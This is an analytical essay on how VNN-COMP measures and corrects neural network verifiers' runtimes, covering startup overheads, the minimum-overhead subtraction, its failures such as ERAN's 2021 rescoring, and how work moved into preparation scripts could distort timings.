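# Fairness of runtime comparisons between neural network verifiers

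## What a neural network verifier does and what its runtime contains

A neural network verifier takes a trained network and a property, and tries to prove that the network has the property for every input in a given region. If the property doesn't hold, the verifier tries to find an input that violates it. Demand for these proofs comes mostly from safety-critical uses, such as aircraft collision avoidance, because testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try.

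Research groups have built many neural network verifiers. Brix, Müller and colleagues counted dozens of papers on the subject every year and observed that practitioners find it hard to decide which tool to use (*First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)*, 2023). VNN-COMP has run yearly since 2020 and ranks verifiers mainly by how many problems they settle within a time limit. The ranking therefore depends on measured runtimes, which include both proving and the time a tool spends launching Python, reading files or waiting for a graphics card. This overhead varies greatly between tools.

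### The verification problem

A network that reads grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, takes 784 brightness values between 0 and 1 as input. It returns ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. If the network correctly classifies an image as a 7, a verifier tries to determine whether it would still answer 7 for every image that can be produced by changing each pixel by up to 0.03, which a person would barely notice. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a benchmark of such problems with 15 images, three networks, and permitted changes of 0.03 and 0.05.

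In general terms there is a network $N$, a set $\phi$ of permitted inputs and a set $\psi$ of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to prove

$$\forall x:\; x \in \phi \Rightarrow N(x) \in \psi.$$

In the example, $\phi$ contains all images whose pixels are each within 0.03 of the original, and $\psi$ contains all score lists in which the 7 has the highest score. Most tools check the opposite statement, that some $x$ in $\phi$ has an output outside $\psi$. If such an $x$ exists, the statement is satisfiable ("sat") and the property is violated. If none exists, the statement is unsatisfiable ("unsat") and the property holds. These terms come from logic solvers.

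A verifier can also answer "unknown" when its method runs out of things to try, or give no answer before the time limit. The two definite answers differ in how hard they are to reach. A single bad image proves a violation, and anyone can check it by running the network on that image. Fast methods called adversarial attacks can find such images, but, as Brix and colleagues point out, a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist. To show that a property holds, a tool has to reason about infinitely many inputs at once.

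### How verifiers reach an answer

A very small network is enough to show the main methods. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

where ReLU, the most common building block in these benchmarks, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The property is that $y$ stays below 1.5. It holds, because $y$ is just the distance between the two inputs and cannot exceed 1. A verifier has to find that out.

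Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer. The difference $z = x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is above 1.5, this doesn't prove the property. The bound is loose because plain intervals don't capture the fact that the two ReLUs can never both be positive. Better versions propagate linear functions instead of numbers. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is at most $(-z+1)/2$. These two bounds add up to exactly 1, which is below 1.5, so the property is proved. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, builds on linear bounds of this kind.

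Branch and bound splits a problem into pieces until the bounds settle each one. In this example, even plain intervals succeed after one split, on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. If the difference is positive or zero, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. The other case is the same with the inputs swapped. Real networks have thousands of ReLUs, and each further split can double the number of cases, so choosing where to split is very important. In the report by Bak and colleagues, the Oxford team behind the verifier OVAL described its method as a splitting strategy, a bounding algorithm and a search for counterexamples. For networks with few inputs, OVAL can split the input region instead of splitting on ReLUs.

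A verifier can also hand work to a general-purpose solver. An LP solver maximises a linear expression under linear constraints; a MILP solver does the same when some variables may take only whole values. A ReLU with input $z$ between bounds $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ and output $a$ becomes

$$a \ge 0,\quad a \ge z,\quad a \le u\,\delta,\quad a \le z - l(1-\delta),\quad \delta \in \{0,1\},$$

where $\delta = 1$ means that the ReLU lets its input through. This is exact, and a MILP solver can in principle finish the whole problem from there. If $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1, what remains is an LP, which is faster to solve but gives only a bound. For the small network that bound is again 1. The methods mix freely, since bound propagation supplies $l$ and $u$. Marabou, a 2021 entrant, put some of its processor cores to work on a MILP with the commercial solver Gurobi while the rest ran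 a procedure of its own.

Many tools try an attack before any of this. NNV, a MATLAB verifier from Vanderbilt University, starts by trying 100 random inputs, according to its *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* page. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, runs an attack, then bound propagation, and never branches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that SuperSimple settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner. Runtimes on a large share of instances may therefore include little search.

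Intervals with one split, linear bounds without a split, and a single LP all prove the same property of the small network. There is no obvious way to convert splits into solver calls, so people compare verifiers in seconds, the only unit they share.

### How VNN-COMP runs a tool

Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Since 2021, every network has come as an ONNX file, a common exchange format for neural networks, and every property as a VNN-LIB file. Before that, people had to convert a benchmark separately for each verifier, according to *DNNV* (2021), and one promising benchmark had no other users because its properties were embedded in the code of a single tool.

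A VNN-LIB file is a short text file that lists the constraints on inputs and outputs that a counterexample would satisfy. It does not contain the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes this separation as deliberate, because it lets verifiers work on the same executable file that people deploy instead of a re-encoded copy. As a result, each tool has to read two files and translate both into the form its own method needs.

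Each VNN-COMP team supplies an installation script, a preparation script and an execution script. The organisers run these on rented Amazon machines, which teams choose from a short list at similar hourly prices. The execution script receives the network file, the property file and the time limit. It starts again for every instance, so nothing stays loaded between runs. α,β-CROWN's competition scripts also kill every Python process on the machine before each run. α,β-CROWN's *Instructions for running the VNN-COMP benchmarks* therefore also describes how to check many properties in one call, which avoids repeated importing and compiling and should give the same answers in less time.

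Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours per benchmark, enough for six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, has 186 instances at 116 seconds each, just under the cap. The text-classification benchmark safeNLP reaches six hours with 1,080 instances at 20 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks in 2026 that exceed the cap, with budgets of 11.5 and 15 hours. The tools' startup overheads that year ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, which can be more than half of a 20-second limit, so the organisers adjust the limits to account for them.

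### What the clock measures

The time between starting a verifier and getting its answer is a sum:

$$T = T_{\text{startup}} + T_{\text{loading}} + T_{\text{conversion}} + T_{\text{search}} + T_{\text{output}}.$$

Startup is everything the tool does before it starts working on the instance. Bak and colleagues give the example of importing the machine-learning library TensorFlow and acquiring the graphics card, which can take about 5 seconds, while some ACAS Xu verifications take less than one second.

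Loading means reading and parsing the network and property files. The property file can be slower to load, even though the network can run to many megabytes. While preparing for the 2024 competition, the developer of *TorchVNNLIB*, a converter for property files, found that the networks loaded quickly from their binary format but the properties loaded slowly from text files. A binary version of the properties loaded 10 to 100 times faster.

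Conversion turns the network into the tool's internal form. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* page describes two steps, from ONNX to a MATLAB network and then to NNV's own format. Tools that work in PyTorch have to turn the ONNX file back into a PyTorch model, and *TorchONNX* found only patchy software for doing this. Conversion also includes compilation when a tool generates machine code for the particular network. The measured runtime excludes this work if a team moves it to the preparation script and only the execution script is timed.

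Search covers the attacks, bounds, splits and solver calls. Output is the writing of the answer and, for a violated property, of the counterexample.

Published figures rarely separate these terms. On one ACAS Xu instance in 2021, the verifier nnenum ran for 7.374 seconds. In VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, the organisers subtracted 1.0 second of startup overhead and reported 6.4 seconds. That figure still includes any loading and conversion time beyond what a tiny test network needs. It was the fastest time on the instance by a clear margin; α,β-CROWN, the overall winner that year, took 64.8 seconds.

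Startup, loading and output belong to the program. They would change if someone rewrote the tool in another language and left the method alone. Conversion belongs mostly to the program as well, although a method that relies on MILP has to build its constraints in any language. Search is where the algorithm does its work, but the seconds spent there are not purely the algorithm's either. For a branch-and-bound tool they come to roughly

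$$T_{\text{search}} \approx k \cdot c,$$

with $k$ the number of subproblems and $c$ the average time for each. The algorithm and its settings largely determine $k$. The cost $c$ depends partly on the algorithm, because tighter bounds take more arithmetic, and partly on the code, the libraries and the machine.

### Two questions a runtime can answer

Someone choosing a tool to verify a network today has to wait for it to start up and parse its input, so that time counts in the comparison. For a researcher who wants to know which algorithm is better to build on, a slow parser is noise. VNN-COMP serves both groups. Brix and colleagues trace its founding to practitioners' difficulty in choosing a tool, and the organisers' site also gives the aim of learning which methods are most effective for which problems.

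Using the same hardware and time limits does not ensure a comparison "based on algorithmic merit rather than engineering choices", although the guide *Verification Benchmarks and Evaluation* claims it does. The tools still differ in programming language and libraries, as *Reliable Benchmarking Requirements and Solutions* (2019) notes of tool comparisons in general.

Two imaginary tools run on the same instance on the same machine. Tool A is a compact compiled program, and tool B is a Python program that depends on a large machine-learning library.

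| Seconds | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Loading and parsing | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Conversion or compilation | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Search | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Output | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 6.5 | 9.0 |

For a user with this one problem, comparing total runtimes is fair, and A is the better choice because it takes 6.5 seconds while B takes 9. But the totals are misleading as evidence about the algorithms. B searches three times faster than A, and only its preliminary steps make it slower overall. Comparing search time alone is fairer to B's algorithm, but it would lead the user to choose the slower tool.

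Which tool is faster for the user also depends on the workload. Verifying 100 such properties of the same network, with a fresh start for each, takes A 650 seconds and B 900. If both tools can handle all 100 in one process and run startup and conversion only once, A takes about 620 seconds and B about 237. If the search took 600 seconds in A and 200 in B, startup and conversion would hardly affect the comparison.

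Even the search times are not enough to answer the researcher's question. Suppose A examined 3,000 subproblems at 2 milliseconds each, and B examined 8,000 at 0.25 milliseconds each. If the bounds take about the same amount of arithmetic in both tools, A has the better splitting strategy and B has the faster code. A's algorithm inside B's program would then finish its search in 0.75 seconds, faster than either tool.

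## Startup time before verification begins

The 5 seconds of startup assumed for tool B is realistic. Five of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition took longer than that to start work on an instance, and the other eight took between 0.9 and 4.1 seconds. Tools restart for every instance, so each one repeats this startup hundreds or thousands of times in one competition.

### What happens before the first bound

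The operating system first creates a process, loads the program file and connects it to the libraries it needs. A compiled program may need little other setup. In 2021, Marabou, a C++ tool, took 0.2 seconds to start, read a tiny network and answer.

Starting a verifier written in Python launches the Python interpreter, which finds, reads and runs each file the program imports. Those files usually import others. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the main machine-learning libraries for Python, each contain many such files and large blocks of compiled code. A verifier may need only a small part of the library for bound propagation, but it normally loads much more. The first import after a machine boots tends to be slower than later ones because the operating system keeps recently read files in memory.

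A tool that computes on a graphics card also has to create a GPU context, the driver's record of one process's use of the card, including its memory and the routines it has loaded. The context disappears when the process ends, so each run has to create a new one. The 5 seconds that Bak and colleagues give for TensorFlow cover both the import and the GPU, without separating them. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, gives a better idea of the GPU's share. In 2021 its overhead was 3.7 seconds in CPU mode, used for two benchmarks, and 7.1 seconds with the GPU, used for the rest. The 3.4-second difference includes loading any extra libraries that GPU mode needs, so the context alone may take less.

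A verifier written in MATLAB cannot start until MATLAB has loaded its runtime, set up the search path for its toolboxes and checked its licence, even when MATLAB runs without opening its desktop window.

Just-in-time compilation adds to the startup time of tools in Julia and JAX. Julia compiles a function when the program first calls it with arguments of particular types. In a session that stays open, only the first call is delayed, but in the competition the delay recurs on every run unless the team has stored compiled code on disk beforehand. NV.jl, a Julia toolbox adapted from a Stanford one, had an overhead of 20.9 seconds in 2021. A large Julia program that recompiles on every run could well take that long, although Bak and colleagues don't break the figure down.

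JAX records the operations that a function performs on arrays of a given shape, then compiles the whole sequence for the CPU or GPU. Arrays of a different shape require another compilation, so networks with different layer widths usually can't share one, and a deeper network has more operations to compile. Timing a tiny test network therefore measures only a small part of the compilation time that larger networks need. Two 2026 entrants, Agate and Bright, use JAX and had overheads of 2.7 and 2.9 seconds. Agate's developer reported that the tool used the GPU except for very small models, so its 2.7 seconds may not include the time to create a GPU context.

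Commercial components check for a valid licence before they run. If the licence is a file on the same machine, the check is local, but if it comes from a licence server, the tool has to connect over the network and wait for a reply. Some tools may not need a licence for every run. α,β-CROWN, for example, requires Gurobi only for certain benchmarks.

### Overheads from 2021 to 2026

The competition measures each tool's startup time as a single figure. The organisers run the tool on trivial instances, which are tiny networks with properties that need hardly any search, and take its shortest runtime on any instance as its overhead. This overhead therefore includes the time spent on loading, conversion and output for a very small problem. A typical start may take longer, since the overhead is the shortest time recorded.

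Overheads in 2021 ranged from 0.2 to 52.2 seconds. In the next two years the slowest tools took 8.2 and 15.9 seconds. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, reported a range from 0.3 to 23.5 seconds. The range was 0.9 to 14.2 seconds a year later, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven tools entered more than once:

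| Overhead in seconds | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Marabou | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | – | – |
| FastBATLLNN | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| Debona | 2.5 | 2.0 | – | – | – | – |
| VeriNet | 2.2 | 3.4 | – | – | – | – |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 3.6 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| PyRAT | – | – | 3.4 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| SobolBox | – | – | – | – | 2.7 | 7.4 |
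| α,β-CROWN | 6.1 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| CORA | – | – | – | 9.9 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| NNV | 8.4 | – | 15.9 | 23.5 | 14.2 | 8.2 |

The remaining tools appear in the results of a single year:

| Year | Tools and overheads in seconds |
|---|---|
| 2021 | randgen 0.3, Venus 1.7, DNNF 2.0, OVAL 5.1, ERAN 7.1 (3.7 in CPU mode), NV.jl 20.9, RPM 52.2 |
| 2022 | CGDTest 1.3, PeregriNN 1.3, AveriNN 3.1, VeraPak 4.6, MN-BaB 8.2 |
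| 2024 | NeVer2 1.5 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck 1.7, Agate 2.7, Bright 2.9, SuperSimple 3.6, n2v 4.1, ACT 10.9 |

RPM, a Stanford tool that computes exact sets of reachable outputs, has the largest startup overhead in any year. Its team entered it only in the ACAS Xu benchmark, where startup took 45% of the 116-second limit. The team's description in the 2021 report does not give the tool's programming language or a reason for the slow start.

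A tool can start slowly and still win. α,β-CROWN took between 5.6 and 7.0 seconds to start in these six years and came first in all of them. nnenum had the shortest overhead in 2026 and finished eleventh. Most benchmarks allow enough time that search quality matters far more than startup time, and the organisers also correct for startup.

The overheads of nnenum and α,β-CROWN barely changed over six years, but those of several other tools changed more. NNV's overhead rose from 8.4 to 23.5 seconds, then fell to 8.2. Hardware may explain some of this. In 2024 NNV ran on the competition's m5 machine, which has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and in 2025 and 2026 it ran on the g5, which has 32 cores and a GPU. But its overhead fell from 14.2 to 8.2 seconds between 2025 and 2026 on the same machine type. The overhead of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, rose from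 3.5 to 6.0 seconds on the m5 and reached 7.5 after the tool moved to the g5.

NeuralSAT's startup overhead of 0.3 seconds in 2024 looks wrong. The Python tool took 3.6 seconds the year before and 5.9 the year after, and Brix and colleagues don't explain the difference. Since the overhead is the shortest run on any instance, a single run that stopped prematurely could have produced this figure. NeuralSAT did have trouble that year, when the organisers initially penalised it for correct answers in an unexpected format.

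The later drop in NeuralSAT's overhead, from 5.9 to 3.2 seconds, is also hard to explain. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same machine type and the same commit, which identifies an exact version of the code. If the 2026 entry is correct and not left over from the year before, the program did not change, so the 2.7-second drop must have come from the installed libraries, the machine or the measurement. In that case, a difference of 2 or 3 seconds between two tools' overheads is weak evidence about how their developers built them.

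### Tools in the same language start at different speeds

Among the Python tools of 2026, nnenum started in 0.9 seconds and SobolBox in 7.4. Both ran on the m5, so neither had to set up a GPU. According to its team, nnenum relies on the ONNX runtime and the free LP solver GLPK. SobolBox samples inputs and uses the theorem prover Z3 and several optimisation methods. The difference in startup time probably comes more from what each program imports than from the Python interpreter, which both have to launch.

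SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN share their main library, auto_LiRPA, which does bound propagation in PyTorch. SuperSimple took 3.6 seconds to start on a machine without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN took 5.6 seconds on one with a GPU. The extra 2 seconds could come from setting up the GPU context or from loading α,β-CROWN's much larger codebase, but the two totals are not enough to tell which.

A verifier can use a GPU and still start quickly. Vibecheck, which Stony Brook researchers created with the coding agent Claude Code, came second in 2026. It runs branch and bound on a GPU and has an overhead of only 1.7 seconds.

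A team may still reduce startup time by moving to another language. In 2026, the Vanderbilt group behind NNV entered a second tool, n2v, which reimplements NNV in Python with PyTorch. On the same type of machine, n2v started in 4.1 seconds and NNV in 8.2. The two tools use similar methods, but n2v is new code, so some of the difference may come from leaving out things NNV had accumulated over the years rather than from the change of language.

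NNV can also be usefully compared with CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich. The CORA team implemented its verification algorithm in MATLAB, according to *Out of the Shadows* (2025), and Ladner and colleagues list a MATLAB licence for both tools. Both ran on the g5 in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 their overheads were similar, at 10.9 seconds for CORA and 14.2 for NNV. In 2026 NNV's overhead fell to 8.2 seconds and CORA's fell to 1.0, which was lower than every other tool's except nnenum's.

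Ladner and colleagues don't explain why CORA's startup time dropped by 9.9 seconds. CORA's developers released a new version in October 2025, between the two competitions, and announced that it significantly improved neural network verification (CORA, 2025). That improvement doesn't explain the drop, because a better verification algorithm doesn't make MATLAB launch faster.

The overhead figure fits two explanations. MATLAB and CORA together may take only about a second to start on this machine, in which case the earlier 10 seconds came from something avoidable, such as loading toolboxes that the competition entry didn't need. Or the launch may have happened outside the timed part of the run, as it would if a tool's preparation script opened a MATLAB session and its execution script only sent work to that session.

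MATLAB did not force a 10-second overhead on CORA. The 2024 and 2025 figures gave reason to think that MATLAB tools start slowly, because CORA and NNV were the two slowest starters, but CORA no longer started slowly in 2026. A quick start is not evidence that a tool computes quickly once it is running.

### Short and long instances

Startup matters most on the safeNLP benchmark. Its networks classify sentences that a language model has already turned into lists of 30 numbers. Each network has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 weights. Computing interval bounds takes one pass through those weights, which a modern processor can finish in well under a millisecond. Most of the runtime is therefore startup and file reading, unless a property needs a lot of splitting.

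ACT, a verification framework from the University of New South Wales, had an overhead of 10.9 seconds in 2026. Under safeNLP's uncorrected 20-second limit, that would leave it 9.1 seconds, about half the 19.1 seconds left to nnenum, whose overhead is 0.9 seconds. For a branch-and-bound tool in which each further split doubles the number of cases, halving the time reduces the search depth by roughly one split. ACT would therefore lose only the instances that it could solve with one more level of splitting. NNV had an overhead of 23.5 seconds in 2024, so it could not have finished a single safeNLP instance within the uncorrected limit.

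The effect on total runtime is larger. At 8.2 seconds per run, NNV's startup adds about 2.5 hours over the 1,080 instances, while nnenum's adds about 16 minutes. A comparison of the two tools' raw total times on safeNLP would therefore include a difference of more than two hours in startup time.

Other benchmarks are much less sensitive. The next table shows what the shortest and longest overheads of 2026 would amount to on five benchmarks, given that year's instance counts and time budgets. The limit is the benchmark average for all except safeNLP and ACAS Xu.

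| Benchmark | Instances | Limit per instance | Share of limit at 0.9 s | Share of limit at 10.9 s | Total startup at 10.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 s | 4.5% | 55% | 3.3 hours |
| CORA benchmark | 180 | 30 s | 3.0% | 36% | 33 minutes |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 0.8% | 9.4% | 34 minutes |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 20 minutes | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.3 minutes |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 1 hour | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1 minutes |

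safeNLP and VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, have the same total budget of six hours. The 10 seconds between the fastest and the slowest starter add up to three hours on safeNLP and three minutes on VGGNet16. The CORA team deliberately chose short limits for its own benchmark, to encourage fast verification. With the 10.9 seconds that CORA itself took to start in 2025, more than a third of such a limit would have gone before it had looked at a network.

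The effect of startup time therefore depends heavily on how many short instances a comparison contains. safeNLP accounts for 32% of the instances in the 2026 main track but less than 5% of the total time budget. Averages over instances give startup a lot of weight, while sums of runtimes probably depend more on the long, hard problems.

For two tools that need the same time $t$ after startup, with overheads $S_A$ and $S_B$, the ratio of their runtimes is

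$$\frac{T_A}{T_B} = \frac{S_A + t}{S_B + t}.$$

Tool A has a startup overhead of 10.9 seconds, and tool B has one of 0.9 seconds. If both then spend $t$ seconds on verification, tool A appears 11 times slower when $t$ is 0.1 seconds, 1.9 times slower when $t$ is 10 seconds, and less than 2% slower when $t$ is ten minutes.

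## How startup time is subtracted and when the correction fails

Since 2021, VNN-COMP's organisers have estimated how long each tool takes to start and corrected for it, to keep slow starts from distorting the results. The estimate is crude, and in 2021 an error of about 3.4 seconds in one tool's overhead swapped third and fourth place.

### The procedure

Bak and colleagues introduced the measurement, and later organisers kept it. If $T_i$ is the wall-clock time of a tool's run on instance $i$, with the trivial instances included, the overhead $\hat S$ is the shortest of these times. The organisers subtract it from every runtime to get the corrected time $T_i'$:

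$$\hat S = \min_i T_i, \qquad T_i' = T_i - \hat S.$$

In 2021 and 2022, the corrected times decided who received the time bonus. The organisers counted any corrected time below 1 second as 1 second and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal. Under these rules, small errors in the overhead did not affect the bonus on very easy instances, but errors of several seconds could.

Subtracting startup time can reverse a comparison between tools. In the 2021 results for ACAS Xu, RPM counts as the fastest tool on nine instances, although none of its runs took less than 52 seconds. NNV counts as fastest on all 29 instances it settled, although none of its runs took less than 8.4 seconds.

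### Reasons for and against subtracting

The decision to subtract startup time came out of the public discussion of the 2021 rules. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest argument for it. According to the paper, people in real applications typically analyse many instances without closing the tool, so it starts only once. Corrected times should therefore be closer to what users experience.

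How good this argument is depends on the number of instances. If one process handles $n$ instances, the average time for each is

$$\bar T = \frac{S}{n} + t,$$

where $S$ is the startup time and $t$ is the average time for everything else. Subtracting all of $S$ is nearly right when $n$ is large. With a 5-second start and 1,000 instances, it is wrong by 0.005 seconds per instance. With one instance it is wrong by the full 5 seconds. An engineer who retrains a network and rechecks one property waits for the whole startup every time. So does anyone whose own program calls the verifier from the command line for a single query.

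Many workloads lie between these extremes. The 186 ACAS Xu instances involve 45 networks, with four properties that apply to all of them and six more that apply to one network each. A tool that can handle only one network per process would have to start 45 times, or about once every four instances. A 5-second start would then add an average of 1.2 seconds per instance, which is longer than some tools take to verify ACAS Xu instances.

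Subtracting startup time also means that a team gains nothing in the ranking by making its tool start faster, although its users would notice the difference. Subtraction is still better for comparing algorithms, but someone with only a few instances to check should add the startup time back.

### ERAN in 2021

The two benchmarks on which ERAN ran without the GPU were ACAS Xu and one that its own team had proposed. Its developers had optimised startup for these two, which is why its overhead there was 3.7 seconds instead of 7.1. The procedure allows only one minimum per tool, so the organisers subtracted 3.7 seconds everywhere. For a GPU run with $t$ seconds of work after startup, the corrected time was therefore

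$$(7.1 + t) - 3.7 = t + 3.4.$$

Even if ERAN had solved an instance instantly, its corrected time would have been 3.4 seconds, so a verifier that took 3 seconds to solve the same instance, excluding startup, would have beaten it.

The organisers changed the scoring after they had presented the results, in response to feedback from tool authors. VNN-COMP's notes on the 2021 results describe a switch in the scoring script called `single_overhead`. When it is on, each tool has one overhead for all benchmarks. When it is off, ERAN has a separate overhead for its two CPU benchmarks. These are the total scores of the top five tools with each setting:

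| Tool | One overhead per tool | Separate overhead per mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.2 | 779.7 | +0.5 |
| VeriNet | 701.2 | 705.0 | +3.8 |
| ERAN | 581.1 | 643.4 | +62.3 |
| OVAL | 582.0 | 581.8 | −0.2 |
| Marabou | 335.3 | 339.0 | +3.7 |

ERAN moved from fourth place to third, ahead of OVAL. The organisers awarded third place to both tools because their order also depended on how to judge contradictory answers.

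Nearly all of ERAN's gain came from time bonuses. With the separate overheads, its bonuses for being fastest on GPU benchmarks account for about 60 points of its total. Since the total rose by 62.3, ERAN must have received hardly any of these bonuses before. On verivital, a benchmark containing image classifiers with pooling layers, VeriNet and ERAN both settled 58 instances, but ERAN scored 98.4% and VeriNet 82.4% because ERAN was among the fastest on 56 instances and VeriNet was never the fastest.

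The change also affected tools whose runtimes had stayed the same. A tool's score on a benchmark is a percentage of the best tool's points. When ERAN took bonuses away from the best tool, that tool's points fell and the other tools' percentages rose. This is probably why VeriNet and Marabou gained almost 4 points each.

ERAN lost points because its developers made it start faster on two benchmarks. If they had kept the slow GPU start on every benchmark, its minimum runtime would have been about 7.1 seconds, and subtracting it would have worked.

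### Other errors in the estimate

In the terms of the runtime sum from the first section, the corrected time contains the search plus a remainder:

$$T_i' - T_{\text{search}} = T_{\text{startup}} + T_{\text{loading}} + T_{\text{conversion}} + T_{\text{output}} - \hat S.$$

The remainder is zero only if these four steps take as long on the real instance as they did on the fastest run, and any extra time they take is counted as search time.

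The organisers documented this error for ERAN's two modes. Brix and colleagues also call the overhead measurement flawed and noisy, but give no figures. The other errors described here are inferred from how the tools work.

In 2022, α,β-CROWN required the commercial solver Gurobi for one benchmark and another, IBM CPLEX, for a second. Bound propagation can settle a trivial instance at once, without either solver. If the verifier loads the solvers only when it needs them, the overhead measured on such an instance excludes the time for loading them and checking their licences, but the corrected times on those two benchmarks include it.

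The correction also falls short for tools that compile code for each network. If compilation takes 0.5 seconds for a trivial network and 8 seconds for a deep one, 7.5 seconds of compilation remain in the deep network's corrected runtime. Subtracting separate overheads for CPU and GPU wouldn't fix this.

Loading time grows with file size. The nn4sys benchmark of 2021 contained neural networks that act as database indexes. Their weight matrices consisted mostly of zeros, but ONNX had no direct way to store such matrices compactly, so the files contained every zero. Three of the networks were 194.2 megabytes each and the other three were 336.5 megabytes each, although each zipped to less than 2 megabytes. Timing a tool on a trivial network doesn't measure how long it takes to read and convert a file this large. α,β-CROWN was fastest on 73 of the 75 nn4sys instances that it settled, and VeriNet,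 ERAN and OVAL were not fastest on any. We can't tell from the corrected times whether α,β-CROWN searched better or handled the huge matrices better before the search began.

Parsing property files also takes time. *TorchVNNLIB* points out that tools usually parse each property from scratch and that a benchmark can contain more than 1,000 properties. A slow parser therefore adds to its tool's runtime on every instance, and the correction subtracts only the time needed to parse a trivial property.

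The correction subtracts a tool's minimum startup time, so every slower start leaves some startup time in the corrected runtime. More remains for a tool whose startup time varies a lot, perhaps because it contacts a licence server, than for one that always takes equally long to start. Suppose a tool's startup takes 5.0, 5.2, 5.3, 5.9 and 6.1 seconds on five runs. The minimum is 5.0 seconds and the average is 5.5, so an average of 0.5 seconds per run remains after the correction. That is more than the 0.2-second margin within which the organisers treated two tools as equally fast.

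A single bad run can also distort a minimum. If NeuralSAT's implausible overhead of 0.3 seconds in 2024 came from a run that stopped early, the estimate was probably 3 to 5 seconds too low for all its other runs, which is about as large as the error for ERAN.

The estimate can also be too high, especially for a tool that can't process the trivial networks, because its fastest run is then on a real instance. FastBATLLNN, a 2022 entrant, accepts only two-level lattice networks. Unless the trivial instances included one, the organisers subtracted some of its verification time along with its startup time. Its estimated overhead was only 0.5 seconds, so the error was at most that.

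### Work in the preparation script

The correction applies to the execution script, not to the preparation script that runs before it. The rules in Müller et al. and Ladner et al. require both scripts but don't specify what the preparation script may do.

Preparation time does not seem to count towards a verifier's runtime. In the results files, nnenum's entry for the ACAS Xu instance that took 7.374 seconds also lists a time of 0.007 seconds, which is probably how long its preparation script ran. The organisers' worked example uses only the 7.374 seconds.

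The script has harmless uses, such as killing leftover processes so that every run starts clean. But a team could also use it to start a process that does the startup work and keeps running, which is one possible explanation for CORA's quick start in 2026.

The next table shows what a team could gain, using a hypothetical tool that takes 5 seconds to start, 2 seconds to convert a real network and 3 seconds to search. The tool converts a trivial network in almost no time.

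| Seconds | Everything in the execution script | Startup moved to preparation | Startup and conversion moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation script | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Execution script | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Measured overhead | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected time | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Moving startup out of the timed run makes the raw runtime much shorter but leaves the corrected time unchanged, because the measured overhead falls by the same amount. If CORA's team did this, it gained no advantage in corrected time.

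A team can get a better time for the same work by moving network conversion out of its tool's execution script, because the correction never removes the 2 seconds that conversion takes there. One could defend leaving conversion untimed, since a user with many properties converts each network only once, but then it should be untimed for every tool.

Computing bounds in the preparation script would be much worse, because bounds are part of the proof. The Model Checking Contest (MCC), a competition for tools that verify models of concurrent systems, has explicit rules about this. Tools must do the computations honestly and can be disqualified for using precomputed results. VNN-COMP could adopt a similar rule that lets the preparation script start processes and convert networks, but not analyse the property.

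Outsiders can check for such shifts. Ladner and colleagues published the competition's evaluation platform in 2026, so anyone with a suitable server can run a submission the way the competition does. Timing both scripts on a few instances would show how much work a team does before the official clock starts.

### From subtraction to longer time limits

The role of the correction changed in 2024. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that there was no time bonus that year and that the organisers used the measured overhead only to adapt the time limits. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues report the same for 2025 and 2026.

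All three reports also contain a sentence from the 2022 rules, according to which the organisers subtract the minimal overhead from the total runtime. The two descriptions seem to contradict each other, but for the question of whether a tool finished in time they amount to the same thing. With a time limit $L$,

$$T_i - \hat S \le L \quad\text{exactly when}\quad T_i \le L + \hat S.$$

A tool with a 5-second overhead and a 20-second limit can run for 25 seconds. Its score is the same whether the organisers extend the limit or subtract 5 seconds from its runtime afterwards.

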